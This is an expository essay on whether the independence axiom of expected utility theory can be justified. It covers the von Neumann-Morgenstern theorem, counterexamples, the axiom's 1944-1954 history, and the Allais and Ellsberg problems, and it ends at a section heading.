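# Can the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory Be Justified?

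## What the independence axiom says and what justifying it would require

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of how a rational person chooses between options with uncertain results. The person assigns a number, a utility, to each possible result, multiplies it by the probability of that result, adds up the products and takes the option with the highest total. Economists and philosophers usually derive the theory from a short list of conditions on preferences, called axioms. The most controversial is the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two gambles not change when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Since about 1950 people have argued over whether a rational person must satisfy this axiom or whether it is only a convenient assumption. If a rational person must satisfy it, some very common attitudes to risk are mistakes.

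### Lotteries and mixtures

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), use the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ordering doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. One can find out by offering her a ticket that leads either to Cardiff or to Amsterdam, and finding the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between the ticket and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is at 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If the chance were tiny, Bangkok would be just above Amsterdam.

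The ticket is a lottery (also called a "prospect" or "gamble"), which is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. An outcome is a final result. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines it as a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. If the traveller minds whether she goes alone, going to Cardiff alone and going with a friend are different outcomes. ApC is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

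A and C may themselves be lotteries, so some lotteries run in two stages. Suppose the traveller receives the ticket with its 3/4 chance of Cardiff if a coin lands heads, and stays at home if it lands tails. Multiplying the probabilities gives her a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, a 1/8 chance of Amsterdam and a 1/2 chance of a week at home. *Reduction of compound lotteries* is the assumption that she values the two-stage lottery exactly as she would a single draw with those final probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson treat reduction as a technical background assumption. Wolfgang Schwarz lists it as a separate axiom in *Preference*, a chapter of a textbook on rational choice.

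Reduction is the assumption that people are indifferent between a lottery in stages and a single draw with the same overall probabilities. If a lottery is just a probability distribution over outcomes, the two are the same object and reduction cannot fail. If the stages count as part of the lottery, reduction can fail, because someone who hates suspense may prefer the single draw. Such a person could obey independence for every lottery in stages and still rank single draws in a way that violates expected utility theory. A defence of independence that splits one draw into stages therefore also relies on reduction.

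### The four axioms

With reduction in the background, four axioms give expected utility theory. They apply to all lotteries A, B and C.

- *Completeness*: the person prefers A to B, or prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then for some probability p she is indifferent between B and ApC.
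- *Independence*: she prefers A to B if and only if she prefers ApC to BpC, for every C and every p above 0 and below 1.

Each of these can be disputed. Steele and Stefánsson question completeness by asking whether a person must be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. The answer depends on what a preference is. If preferences are dispositions to choose, completeness holds automatically because the person has to choose something, but if they are judgements about what is better, she may have no judgement about these two worlds.

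People who cross a street to pick up a $10 bill accept a small chance of death for $10, as continuity allows. Continuity can still look absurd at first, because few people would say that they would accept any chance of death for that amount.

The independence axiom can be illustrated with the same traveller, who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. Suppose a strike will ground all flights with probability 1/2, in which case she spends the week at home whatever she has booked. Either booking now gives her an even chance of her destination or home. Under the axiom, she should still book Cardiff, however good or bad a week at home would be. The axiom also requires the converse, that if she would book Cardiff under threat of a strike, she should prefer Cardiff when there is no such threat. (The probability p of flying has to be above 0, since otherwise both bookings amount to a week at home.) Several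 weaker versions of independence are also in use, and they matter for the money-pump arguments of the 2020s.

The axiom is hard to dispute in the strike example. Problems arise when the common part seems to change the significance of the parts that differ. Steele and Stefánsson describe complementarities between a lottery's possible outcomes, and observe that in some famous examples people violate independence without seeming irrational.

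### What the theorem proves

The central result carries the names of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published their theory of utility in 1944. In its modern form it concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, with a number u(x) for each outcome x, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

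EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome x₁, and so on. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. The holiday utilities 0, 3/4 and 1 could equally be 1, 4 and 5, just as the same temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

A sketch of the proof shows where independence is used. Let Best and Worst be the traveller's top and bottom outcomes, and suppose she prefers Best to Worst. By continuity, each outcome x has a number u(x) such that she is indifferent between x and a lottery that gives Best with probability u(x) and Worst otherwise, as in the holiday measurement. Now take any lottery L and replace one of its prizes with the matching lottery between Best and Worst. The rest of L is a common component before and after the swap, so by independence she is indifferent to the swap. (The axiom is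 about strict preference, but given completeness it covers indifference too. If she preferred ApC to BpC she would have to prefer A to B, so if she is indifferent between A and B she must be indifferent between the mixtures.) Once she has swapped every prize, only Best and Worst remain, and by reduction the overall chance of Best is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). Independence also implies that between two lotteries over Best and Worst alone, she prefers the one with the higher chance of Best. She therefore ranks all lotteries by that sum.

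For example, a ticket might give an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Bangkok is equivalent to a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so replacing Bangkok with that gamble turns the ticket into a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. This has utility 0.375, half the utility of Bangkok.

So continuity provides the numbers, and independence allows the traveller to add them up. Her preferences are then *linear in the probabilities*, which means that a given shift of probability from one outcome to another changes the value of a ticket by the same amount, whatever the starting probabilities. Moving a tenth of the probability from Amsterdam to Bangkok adds 0.075 to the value of a ticket, whether the chance of Bangkok rises from 0 to 10 per cent or from 90 to 100 per cent. Without independence, the last tenth could add more because it makes Bangkok certain.

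The same point follows algebraically. If we write each lottery as a list of probabilities, ApC is pA + (1 − p)C and BpC is pB + (1 − p)C. Their difference is p(A − B), which does not depend on C. Independence requires that the preference between ApC and BpC not depend on C either.

### What the theorem leaves open

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they maximise the expectation of some function. It does not follow that anybody's preferences ought to do either. Peter Fishburn remarks in a survey of utility theory that most such theories, without their interpretation, are abstract mathematics about relations between pairs of things. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz sets out the premises needed to get from the theorem to advice. The first is that a rational agent's preferences satisfy completeness,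 transitivity, continuity, independence and reduction. It follows by the theorem that some utility function represents those preferences, and this is the only step that mathematics supplies. The second premise is that this function is the agent's true utility function. The conclusion is that a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. In a later chapter, Schwarz says that to complete the argument one would have to explain why the axioms are requirements of rationality.

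*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a good reply to the claim that expected utility needs no axioms because the value of a gamble just is the average of how good its outcomes are. The reply is that "utility" has two meanings. It can mean how much a person values an outcome when no risk is involved, or it can mean the function u, which comes from her choices between lotteries and so already includes her attitude to risk. The traveller may enjoy Bangkok midway between Amsterdam and Cardiff, but still demand a 3/4 chance of Cardiff before she gives up a sure trip to Bangkok, because she dislikes the risk of ending up in Amsterdam. Then u(Bangkok) is 0.75, while her enjoyment is 0.5. The fact that she maximises the average of u is therefore no reason to think that she averages her enjoyment, or that she should.

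The theorem also covers only lotteries with known probabilities. When the probabilities are not given, the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle takes the place of independence.

### Independence does not follow from the other axioms

Completeness, transitivity and continuity do not together entail independence, as a single counterexample shows. A defender of independence therefore has to argue for it separately, even to someone who accepts the other three axioms.

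Suppose someone is choosing a holiday for two friends and wants to avoid one that suits either of them badly. Let u(x) and v(x) measure how well outcome x suits the first and second friend, each on a scale from 0 to 1. She multiplies the expected values of u and v for each lottery and prefers the lottery with the higher product, E[u] × E[v]. Option A suits the first friend perfectly and the second hardly at all, B suits only the second, and C suits only the first.

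| Lottery | Expected u | Expected v | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Even mix of A and C | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Even mix of B and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

She prefers A to B, by 0.1 to 0, but she prefers the even mix of B and C to the even mix of A and C, by 0.25 to 0.05, which violates independence. Her preference reverses in the same way for any p between 0 and 0.9, because the product is p(1 − p) for BpC and 0.1p for ApC.

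Her ranking satisfies the other three axioms. It is complete and transitive because she assigns every lottery a number and ranks lotteries by the size of that number. It is continuous because the product for a mixture changes smoothly as p changes, so it takes every value between the products of the two lotteries in the mixture.

In the example, B and C each give one friend everything and the other nothing, but they favour different friends, so a mixture of the two gives both friends a decent prospect. A and C favour the same friend, so mixing them achieves little. The chooser's score is quadratic in the probabilities, because multiplying out the two expected values gives a sum over pairs of outcomes in which each term contains a product of two probabilities. *On The Independence Axiom* mentions a family of theories of this form, the quadratic utility of Chew, Epstein and Segal.

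A defender of independence could object that the chooser is unreasonable on other grounds. If A, B and C are final outcomes, she thinks A is a better outcome than B, yet she ranks the mixture lower when A replaces B. This violates *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one lottery is better than another if, for every level of outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some level a higher chance. The objection has force, but it appeals to a further principle, which is weaker than independence. Economists have since built rankings that satisfy stochastic dominance but violate independence. The example is meant only to show that the other three axioms don't imply independence, and it shows this even if the chooser is unreasonable.

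*On The Independence Axiom* compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate. For about two thousand years mathematicians tried to derive the postulate from Euclid's other assumptions, until János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky found consistent geometries without it. The comparison holds as a point about logic. The essay's sequel, *the entangled dimensions of decision theory*, states more carefully that expected utility follows from the axioms together, not from independence alone, and that rejecting independence is not in itself inconsistent. But consistency is a weak requirement. A person who prefers more pain to less, for no reason, may meet it. The counterexample therefore leaves open that rationality requires independence on some other ground, but anyone who defends the axiom this way must state that ground as a premise beyond the other three axioms.

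### Four things people mean by accepting the axiom

"I accept independence" can express at least four different claims, and a good reason for one of them is often no reason for another.

The claim to be justified may be that independence is a requirement of reason. On this view, a person who violates independence makes a mistake whatever her tastes, much as a person with contradictory beliefs does. Gustafsson defends this view, and most of the philosophical dispute is about it.

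Independence may instead be part of what someone means by "utility". Lara Buchak, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes constructivists, who hold that a person's preferences define her utility function. On their view, there is no fact about how much utility Bangkok has for the traveller apart from her preferences, including those between lotteries. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, it is then trivially true that she maximises expected utility. But a person who violates independence has no utility function of that kind to maximise, so the definition does not show that she has made an error. Other theorists take utility to be a real quantity, such as strength of desire. Buchak counts among them the French economist Maurice Allais, who became the axiom's best-known critic. For them, the axiom still needs justification, because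 one can know exactly how strongly a person desires each outcome and still ask why she should judge lotteries by their average utility and ignore the spread.

An economist may also adopt independence as an idealisation, knowing that it is not exactly true of anyone. Schwarz points out that measuring anything we cannot observe directly requires an assumption about how it relates to what we can observe. People once measured temperature by the expansion of mercury in a tube, and the holiday tickets are used to measure utility in a similar way. Such an assumption is justified by how useful its results are, and it may be useful for one class of choices and misleading for another.

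Last, independence can be a hypothesis about how people behave. As a general description, it does badly. Buchak notes that typical individuals do not conform to expected utility theory, and that economists have developed a range of descriptive alternatives in response. That counts against the hypothesis, but at most indirectly against the claim about what reason requires, just as people's mistakes in long division don't cast doubt on arithmetic. Behaviour could count indirectly against that claim if people who break the axiom think it over carefully, understand the objection and still see nothing to correct.

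### When an argument for the axiom is circular

Showing that reason requires independence takes a valid argument. Such an argument is circular when only someone who already accepts independence would accept its premises. This test is more useful than asking whether the premises logically contain the conclusion, because that is true of every valid argument, and every proof would then count as circular.

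Steele and Stefánsson report the usual intuition behind the axiom, that preferences between lotteries should depend only on the features in which the lotteries differ, not on what they have in common. This explains the axiom clearly, but it fails the test as an argument for it. The chooser for the two friends believes that the common part matters, since C gives the first friend what B does not. She would accept the premise only after giving up the view that the argument was supposed to change. The premise that a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of what its prizes are worth fails for the same reason.

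In the money-pump argument for transitivity, by comparison, a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will, it seems, pay a penny for each of three swaps and end up with what she had at the start, three pence poorer. The premise is that a rational person does not pay for something she could have kept for free. This premise does not restate transitivity, and a person with circular preferences has reason to accept it if she likes money. Schwarz describes a gap in the simple version of the argument. A person who knows all the offers in advance can work out where the swaps lead and refuse to trade. This gap does not make the argument circular, and a better sequence of offers might close it.

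The test is harder to apply when an argument has several premises. A doubter may find each premise attractive before learning that together they entail independence. The argument is not circular, but she can respond by giving up a premise. Whether that is sensible or evasive depends on the reasons she already had for accepting or doubting it. If her grounds for doubting independence were also grounds for doubting that premise, the argument has only shifted the disagreement to the premise. The person choosing for the two friends would readily agree not to throw money away. But she may well reject the claim that the chance of C should stop counting once a coin has landed and C can no longer happen, because that chance was what the first friend got out of the arrangement.

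## 1944 to 1954: how the axiom was found and first defended

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence among the axioms in their 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They required preferences to be complete and transitive, and they required a mixture of a better and a worse item to rank between the two. They added two continuity conditions and two rules for calculating with mixtures, one of which is reduction. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) reports that the absence of independence caused great confusion. Anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies independence, so the theorem could be correct only if von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed independence implicitly.

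### An axiom inside the notation

Independence came in through the objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms described. They called these objects "utilities", and each one was a whole class of lotteries among which the person is indifferent, rather than a single lottery. If a traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, the two belong to one class, and the theory treats them as a single item. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, complains that they did this "without warning" and did not make it clear until their second edition, in 1947.

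They then mixed these classes in given proportions, as if mixing lotteries. But "an even chance of this item or a week at home" has a definite value only if it makes no difference which member of the class the traveller gets. The notation therefore assumes that if she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between ApC and BpC. That is independence for indifference. (The person choosing a holiday for two friends violates it: she is indifferent between B and C, but prefers an even mix of the two to C alone.)

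The version for strict preference follows from this and the printed axioms. Suppose the traveller prefers A to B and B to C. By continuity, she is indifferent between B and AqC for some probability q between 0 and 1. She can therefore replace B with AqC inside BpC, which by reduction then gives A with probability pq and C otherwise. ApC gives A the higher probability p, so she prefers ApC to BpC. The argument needs only small changes for the other orderings of A, B and C.

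Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that people can imagine events combined with probabilities, "and therefore the same must be assumed for the utilities attached ...". They defended this step by analogy with mass in physics. If we replace one of two objects on a scale with another of equal mass, the total stays the same, which is why it makes sense to add masses. Fishburn and Wakker reply that the rule for masses is an undisputed empirical finding, whereas experiments on risk have amply shown that the rule for lotteries is not. The word "therefore" thus contains the whole disputed assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also wanted each axiom to have an immediate intuitive meaning so that readers could judge it directly, but readers could not judge independence this way because it was not among the listed axioms.

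Norman Dalkey, who took part in discussions of the theory at the RAND Corporation, explained the hidden assumption in a little-noticed 1949 paper. The explanation became generally known after the French economist Edmond Malinvaud published it in 1952. In the 1953 preface to their third edition, von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that their discussion of "natural operations" already covered the basis of what they called the Samuelson-Malinvaud independence axiom, but they still did not add it to their list of axioms.

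### Utility as a definition

The 1944 book also contains the earliest support for interpreting expected utility as a modelling choice. After presenting their axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern asked, "Have we not shown too much?" They had derived that utilities combine like mathematical expectations, though people had long questioned whether a gamble is worth its expectation. A person might, for example, enjoy or dislike taking a chance in itself, which a calculation of expectations seems unable to account for.

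Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Given the axioms, such a thing exists, and a "specific utility of gambling" cannot be formulated without contradiction "on this level". They named reduction as the axiom that comes closest to excluding a pleasure in gambling, and thought it plausible unless one used a much more refined psychology than economists then had.

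Like the constructivists' definition of utility, this one shows only that enjoying gambling contradicts these axioms, not that it is a mistake. Later theorists did formulate a utility of gambling, but according to the paper *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, they had to give up either stochastic dominance or transitivity. Giving up either is a serious drawback, which explains why few people have proposed such theories.

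Someone who cares about suspense can question reduction. But a person who cares only about how the final probabilities are spread over good and bad results can accept reduction and still reject independence. The 1944 discussion contains no argument against her position.

### Rubin, Marschak and Nash

Several people stated the missing axiom within about a year of each other. The statistician Herman Rubin put it in the "if and only if" form in an abstract and a working paper of 1949. Jacob Marschak, a leading member of the Cowles Commission, and the mathematician John Nash published the first full statements in the same issue of *Econometrica* in 1950. Both used the version for indifference. Neither claimed to have invented it. Fishburn and Wakker suggest that Marschak and his colleagues already considered the condition common knowledge, and add that nobody could have foreseen how central it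 would become.

Marschak took a different view of what the axioms were for. He objected to starting from classes of indifferent lotteries, since people choose between the lotteries themselves. He also presented his postulates as extending the rules of logic to decisions. On that view, a person who violates them is unreasonable, so defending the axioms requires more than saying that they define a convenient number.

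Marschak's paper also introduced a diagram, which *The Early Debates*, an online history of the theory, uses to show how restrictive the axiom is. For the traveller's three cities, the horizontal axis is the chance of Amsterdam, the vertical axis is the chance of Cardiff, and the remaining probability goes to Bangkok. Every lottery over the three cities is then a point in a triangle, and lines connect the lotteries she likes equally. If she maximises expected utility, these lines are straight and parallel. With utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 3/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, their slope is 3, because moving one percentage point of probability from Bangkok to Amsterdam lowers her expected utility by as much as moving three points from Bangkok to Cardiff raises it.

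Straightness and parallelism come from different assumptions. The axioms printed in 1944 require that a mixture always rank between its two components, which makes each line straight. But the slopes can still differ across the triangle, so that three points of Cardiff compensate for one point of Amsterdam in one place and five are needed elsewhere. Full independence rules this out by making the lines parallel. Friedman and Savage, both then at the University of Chicago, had claimed in 1948 that the weaker conditions were enough for expected utility, but Paul Samuelson, an economist at MIT, convinced Savage that they were not.

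### Samuelson's change of mind

Samuelson opposed the theory at the time. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati, 2016) recounts that he wrote three papers attacking it between mid-April and early May 1950. He had regarded the theory as a simple approximation, like the assumption that people discount the future at a constant rate. Friedman and Savage had tried to infer the shape of people's utility for money from their purchases of both insurance and lottery tickets. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a blog post based on Moscati's article, quotes Samuelson's response: "there's as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal".

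Samuelson corresponded with Savage, Friedman and Marschak from May to September, and by the end he had accepted expected utility. According to Moscati, Savage had changed his own reasons for supporting it. Marschak first pointed out the independence axiom to Samuelson, as Samuelson later said. *The Early Debates* instead credits Samuelson with finding it independently. Samuelson coined the name "strong independence", and other economists soon credited him with the axiom as well.

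The accounts differ on which argument persuaded Samuelson. Fishburn and Wakker report that Savage first used a book-making argument, that someone with the wrong preferences will accept a set of bets that together lose money. That summer, Samuelson found another argument that he thought more convincing. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* instead credits a sentence in one of Savage's letters. Savage wrote that "any sane preferer" would prefer one action to another if its consequence is at least as good in every possible event and better in some event. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same correspondence. Either way, Samuelson came to accept the axiom as a requirement on rational choice, having earlier seen the theory as a mere convenience.

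### Prizes that exclude one another

Samuelson's preferred argument starts from consumer theory. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, because the two complement each other. Other goods are substitutes, so a person with plenty of pears may care less about apples. So it is usually wrong to value a basket of goods by adding up separate values for its contents. In his 1940 doctoral dissertation, Samuelson had derived a condition under which the sum is correct.

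Prizes in a lottery are different because the winner gets only one of them. Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, described "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'", which convinced him that there was much to be said for the axiom. The argument can be put in three steps:

1. What two baskets have in common can affect the choice between them only because the owner uses it together with the rest.
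2. Nobody ever receives two prizes of a lottery together.
3. So a prize that two lotteries have in common should not affect the choice between them.

Dalkey and Marschak also used this argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already stressed that the alternatives in a lottery are mutually exclusive, but they used this to defend the weaker condition that a mixture ranks between its components.

The argument does answer one objection. *The Early Debates* describes two travel agencies, one offering a ticket to Paris and the other a ticket to London, and a customer who prefers Paris. Both agencies then change their offer so that the customer has a 20 per cent chance of getting vouchers for London theatres instead of the trip. The vouchers would go well with a trip to London, but they give her no reason to switch to the London agency, because if she gets them she stays at home whichever agency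 she chose.

In a second version, the 20 per cent prize is a film set in Paris. A customer of the Paris agency who wins it may be too disappointed to enjoy it, while a customer of the London agency may enjoy it. This can give a customer a reason to choose London, even though she still receives only one prize. A defender of independence can reply that watching the film in a bad mood and watching it in a good mood are different outcomes, so the two lotteries do not share this prize. The example therefore does not by itself refute the axiom.

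A harder case involves no disappointment. Suppose an investor values a lottery at its average prize minus a deduction for how spread out the prizes are. The deduction is half the average gap between the results of two independent plays of the lottery. She compares £30 for certain (A) with an even chance of £100 or nothing (B), and then mixes each evenly with £100 for certain (C).

| Lottery | Average prize | Deduction for spread | Value |
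|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30 | £0 | £30 |
| B | £50 | £25 | £25 |
| Even mix of A and C | £65 | £17.50 | £47.50 |
| Even mix of B and C | £75 | £18.75 | £56.25 |

She prefers A to B, but prefers the mix of B and C to the mix of A and C, which violates independence. Mixing in C makes A less certain but B steadier, since the mix of B and C pays £100 three times out of four. She knows she will receive only one prize, but the chances complement each other, and she has all of them at once until the draw.

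Her ranking also respects stochastic dominance, meaning that she never turns down a better chance of more money. She values a lottery at the average of the lower result in two independent plays, and any improvement in the chances raises that average. Under expected utility she could still dislike risk, by valuing each extra pound less than the one before, but how much a bad result counts against a lottery could not depend on the rest of the lottery.

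The investor disagrees with the first step of Samuelson's argument. Joint use is one reason a common part can matter, and exclusivity removes that reason, but there may be others. *The Early Debates* makes this point by distinguishing complementary outcomes, which independence permits, from complementary lotteries, which it forbids. To get from exclusive prizes to the axiom, Samuelson has to assume that nobody is allowed to care about the shape of the whole lottery, and the investor does care about it. His argument explains why independence is more plausible for lotteries than the corresponding condition is for shoes, but it gives her no reason to change her mind.

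### The sure-thing principle

Savage had a different argument, which he extended to choices without known probabilities. He presented it at a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, where Allais attacked the axiom with examples in which even Savage is said to have made choices that violated it. Savage's best-known illustration of his argument is in his 1954 book. A businessman is considering buying property before an election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win. So he should buy now, although he doesn't know who will win.

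The formal principle concerns acts, each of which has a consequence in every possible state of the world. States in which two acts have the same consequence should not affect the choice between them. In an example from Fishburn and Wakker, one bet on a three-horse race pays $3, $0 or $7 if the first, second or third horse wins, and another pays $3, $1 or $5. Someone who prefers the first bet should still prefer it if both bets pay $4 instead of $3 when the first horse wins.

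The advice to the businessman follows in two steps. He prefers owning the property whoever wins to owning it only if the Democrat wins, because the two differ only if the Republican wins, and in that case he would rather own it. He also prefers owning it only if the Democrat wins to never owning it, because these differ only if the Democrat wins, and in that case too he would rather own it. By transitivity, he prefers buying outright to not buying.

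Applying this to lotteries gives what Fishburn describes as the usual defence of independence. We can treat ApC and BpC as two-stage lotteries in which the first stage decides between C and the other prize, A or B. Both lead to C with the same probability, and the person is equally well off under either lottery if she gets C. So her choice should depend only on whether she prefers A or B.

The investor can face the same choice in two stages. If a coin lands heads, she gets £100 whatever she does, and if it lands tails, she gets whichever of A and B she chose beforehand. If she knew the coin would land tails, she would choose A, and if she knew it would land heads, she would have nothing to choose. By the businessman's reasoning, she should choose A. But she chooses B, because until the coin lands, the chance of £100 makes B steadier. Once it has landed tails, that chance is gone, and she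 would rather have A. Later defenders of independence based arguments on her wish to switch from B to A.

Savage infers what the businessman should choose before he knows who has won from what he would choose if he knew. The investor accepts this inference when the events leave her with final outcomes, since she will buy if buying gives her more money in every state, but she rejects it when they leave her with further lotteries. The sentence in Savage's letter to Samuelson is ambiguous in the same way. The investor, like almost anyone, would agree with it if "consequences" means final outcomes. But if consequences can be lotteries, the sentence and reduction together imply independence, because A counts as a better consequence than B whatever else might have happened. Much of the businessman example's appeal may come from reading it as a claim about final outcomes, which the investor accepts.

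### From separability to expected utility

The sure-thing principle is a form of *separability*: preferences over some parts of a whole do not depend on the other parts. Economists had already studied separability for goods. Bread and milk are separable from tea, for instance, if the amount of milk that makes up for a lost loaf does not depend on how much tea the person has. With three or more goods and suitable continuity conditions, if every group of goods is separable from the rest, we can value a bundle by adding up a number for each good.

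Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, later used this link between separability and additivity to restate the case for expected utility, in his essay series *On expected utility* (2022). Possible states of the world take the place of goods. If preferences are separable across states, then under similar conditions the value of an act is a sum with one term for each state:

V(f) = V₁(f₁) + V₂(f₂) + … + Vₙ(fₙ)

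Here f₁ is the consequence of act f in the first state, and so on. Each state can have its own function, so this is not yet expected utility. For example, someone may value an umbrella much more in the state where it rains than in the state where it doesn't, and the gap may be too large for a difference in probability to explain.

Fishburn and Wakker close the gap for known probabilities by assuming that the person cares only about the probability of each consequence, not about which state produces it. If all n states are equally likely, swapping the consequences of two states then leaves the value of the act unchanged. So the functions V₁ to Vₙ must be the same, apart from constants that do not affect the ranking. The value of an act is then a sum of one function over equally likely states, which is an expected utility, and continuity extends the result to other probabilities. Under these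 assumptions the sure-thing principle and independence are equivalent. The proof is harder than people have sometimes thought, and Fishburn and Wakker note that a derivation Friedman and Savage gave in 1952 is not fully rigorous.

This version of the argument has the advantage of not assuming that a lottery is worth the average of its prizes. It derives the sum from a condition on preferences that does not involve sums. But the investor's preferences are not separable across states, because the value she puts on a bad result in one state depends on what she would have received in the others. The same mathematics applies to a basket of shoes, where the sensible conclusion is that preferences are not separable. A defender of expected utility therefore needs a reason to treat states differently from shoes. The obvious reason is Samuelson's, that only one state can be actual, but the investor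 has already granted this without giving up her preferences.

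## From 1953: choices that break the axiom, and whether people stand by them

In 1953 Allais published a pair of choices in which many people seem to agree with the hypothetical investor who cares about the shape of a whole lottery. Experimenters have since tried to find out whether these people are making a mistake they would correct if someone pointed it out, or whether they understand the axiom and reject it.

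### Allais's two problems

Allais asked people to choose one option from each of two pairs, using sums of 100 and 500 million francs. The table gives the dollar version from Starmer's *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (2000).

| Problem | Option | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | Three-way gamble | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 2 | 11 per cent chance | 0% | 11% | 89% |
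| 2 | 10 per cent chance | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people take the sure million in problem 1 and the 10 per cent chance in problem 2. No utility function fits both choices. If a person maximises expected utility and prefers the sure million to the three-way gamble, then

u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.89 u($1M) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($1M) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1M) > 0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u(0).

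If she also prefers the 10 per cent chance to the 11 per cent chance, then

0.10 u($5M) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u($1M) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u($5M) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u($1M).

This is the reverse of what her choice in problem 1 requires. The contradiction arises whatever the three utilities are, so supposing that she hates risk or has little use for a fifth million doesn't remove it.

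To see that independence is at stake, let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. An 11 per cent chance of playing L is a 10 per cent chance of $5 million plus a 1 per cent chance of nothing, so both problems offer an 11 per cent chance of either $1 million or L. The other 89 per cent gives $1 million in problem 1 and nothing in problem 2, whichever option she takes. In the notation ApC, A is $1 million, B is L, p is 0.11, and only C changes between the problems. Under independence C makes no difference, so she should either take the sure million in problem 1 and the 11 per cent chance in problem 2, or take the three-way gamble in problem 1 and the 10 per cent chance in problem 2.

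This rewriting uses reduction. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that the choices could come from a failure of reduction, of independence, or of both. Most theorists blame independence, perhaps mainly for the practical reason that rival theories are easier to develop if they keep reduction.

### A simpler problem, and an urn

Allais also found a conflict using lotteries with only one prize each. In Starmer's example, many people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but many of the same people prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Economists call this the *common-ratio problem*, because the chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first. If we set u(0) to 0, the first choice requires u($3,000) > 0.8 u($4,000). The second requires 0.2 u($4,000) > 0.25 u($3,000), and multiplying by four gives the opposite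 inequality, 0.8 u($4,000) > u($3,000). The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75 per cent chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both. Mongin reports that people violate expected utility clearly more often here than in problems like Allais's million-dollar pair.

In the early 1960s, Daniel Ellsberg used an urn example to challenge the sure-thing principle. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

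| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that Savage's theory covers subjective probability and subjective utility in a single set of axioms for preference. The theory infers probabilities from preferences instead of taking them as given, so someone who prefers the bet on red to the bet on black must think red more likely. Yellow pays the same in both of the other bets, so if she prefers "black or yellow", she must also think black more likely than red, and no probabilities fit both choices.

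She has an obvious reason for them. She knows that the chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of "black or yellow" is 2/3, but the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* gives her some support. It holds that an account of rational belief should distinguish well-founded assessments from arbitrary ones, and a probability of 1/3 for black would be arbitrary. Zappia writes in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* that Ellsberg supported the new subjective approach and objected only to Savage's strict version of it. Savage never really engaged with the objection in print.

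Choices about the urn don't violate the independence axiom itself, because it concerns lotteries with known probabilities. A person can maximise expected utility whenever she knows the odds and still avoid bets whose odds she doesn't know. Allais's problems are a harder test of the axiom because they state every probability.

### Why Allais thought the choices reasonable

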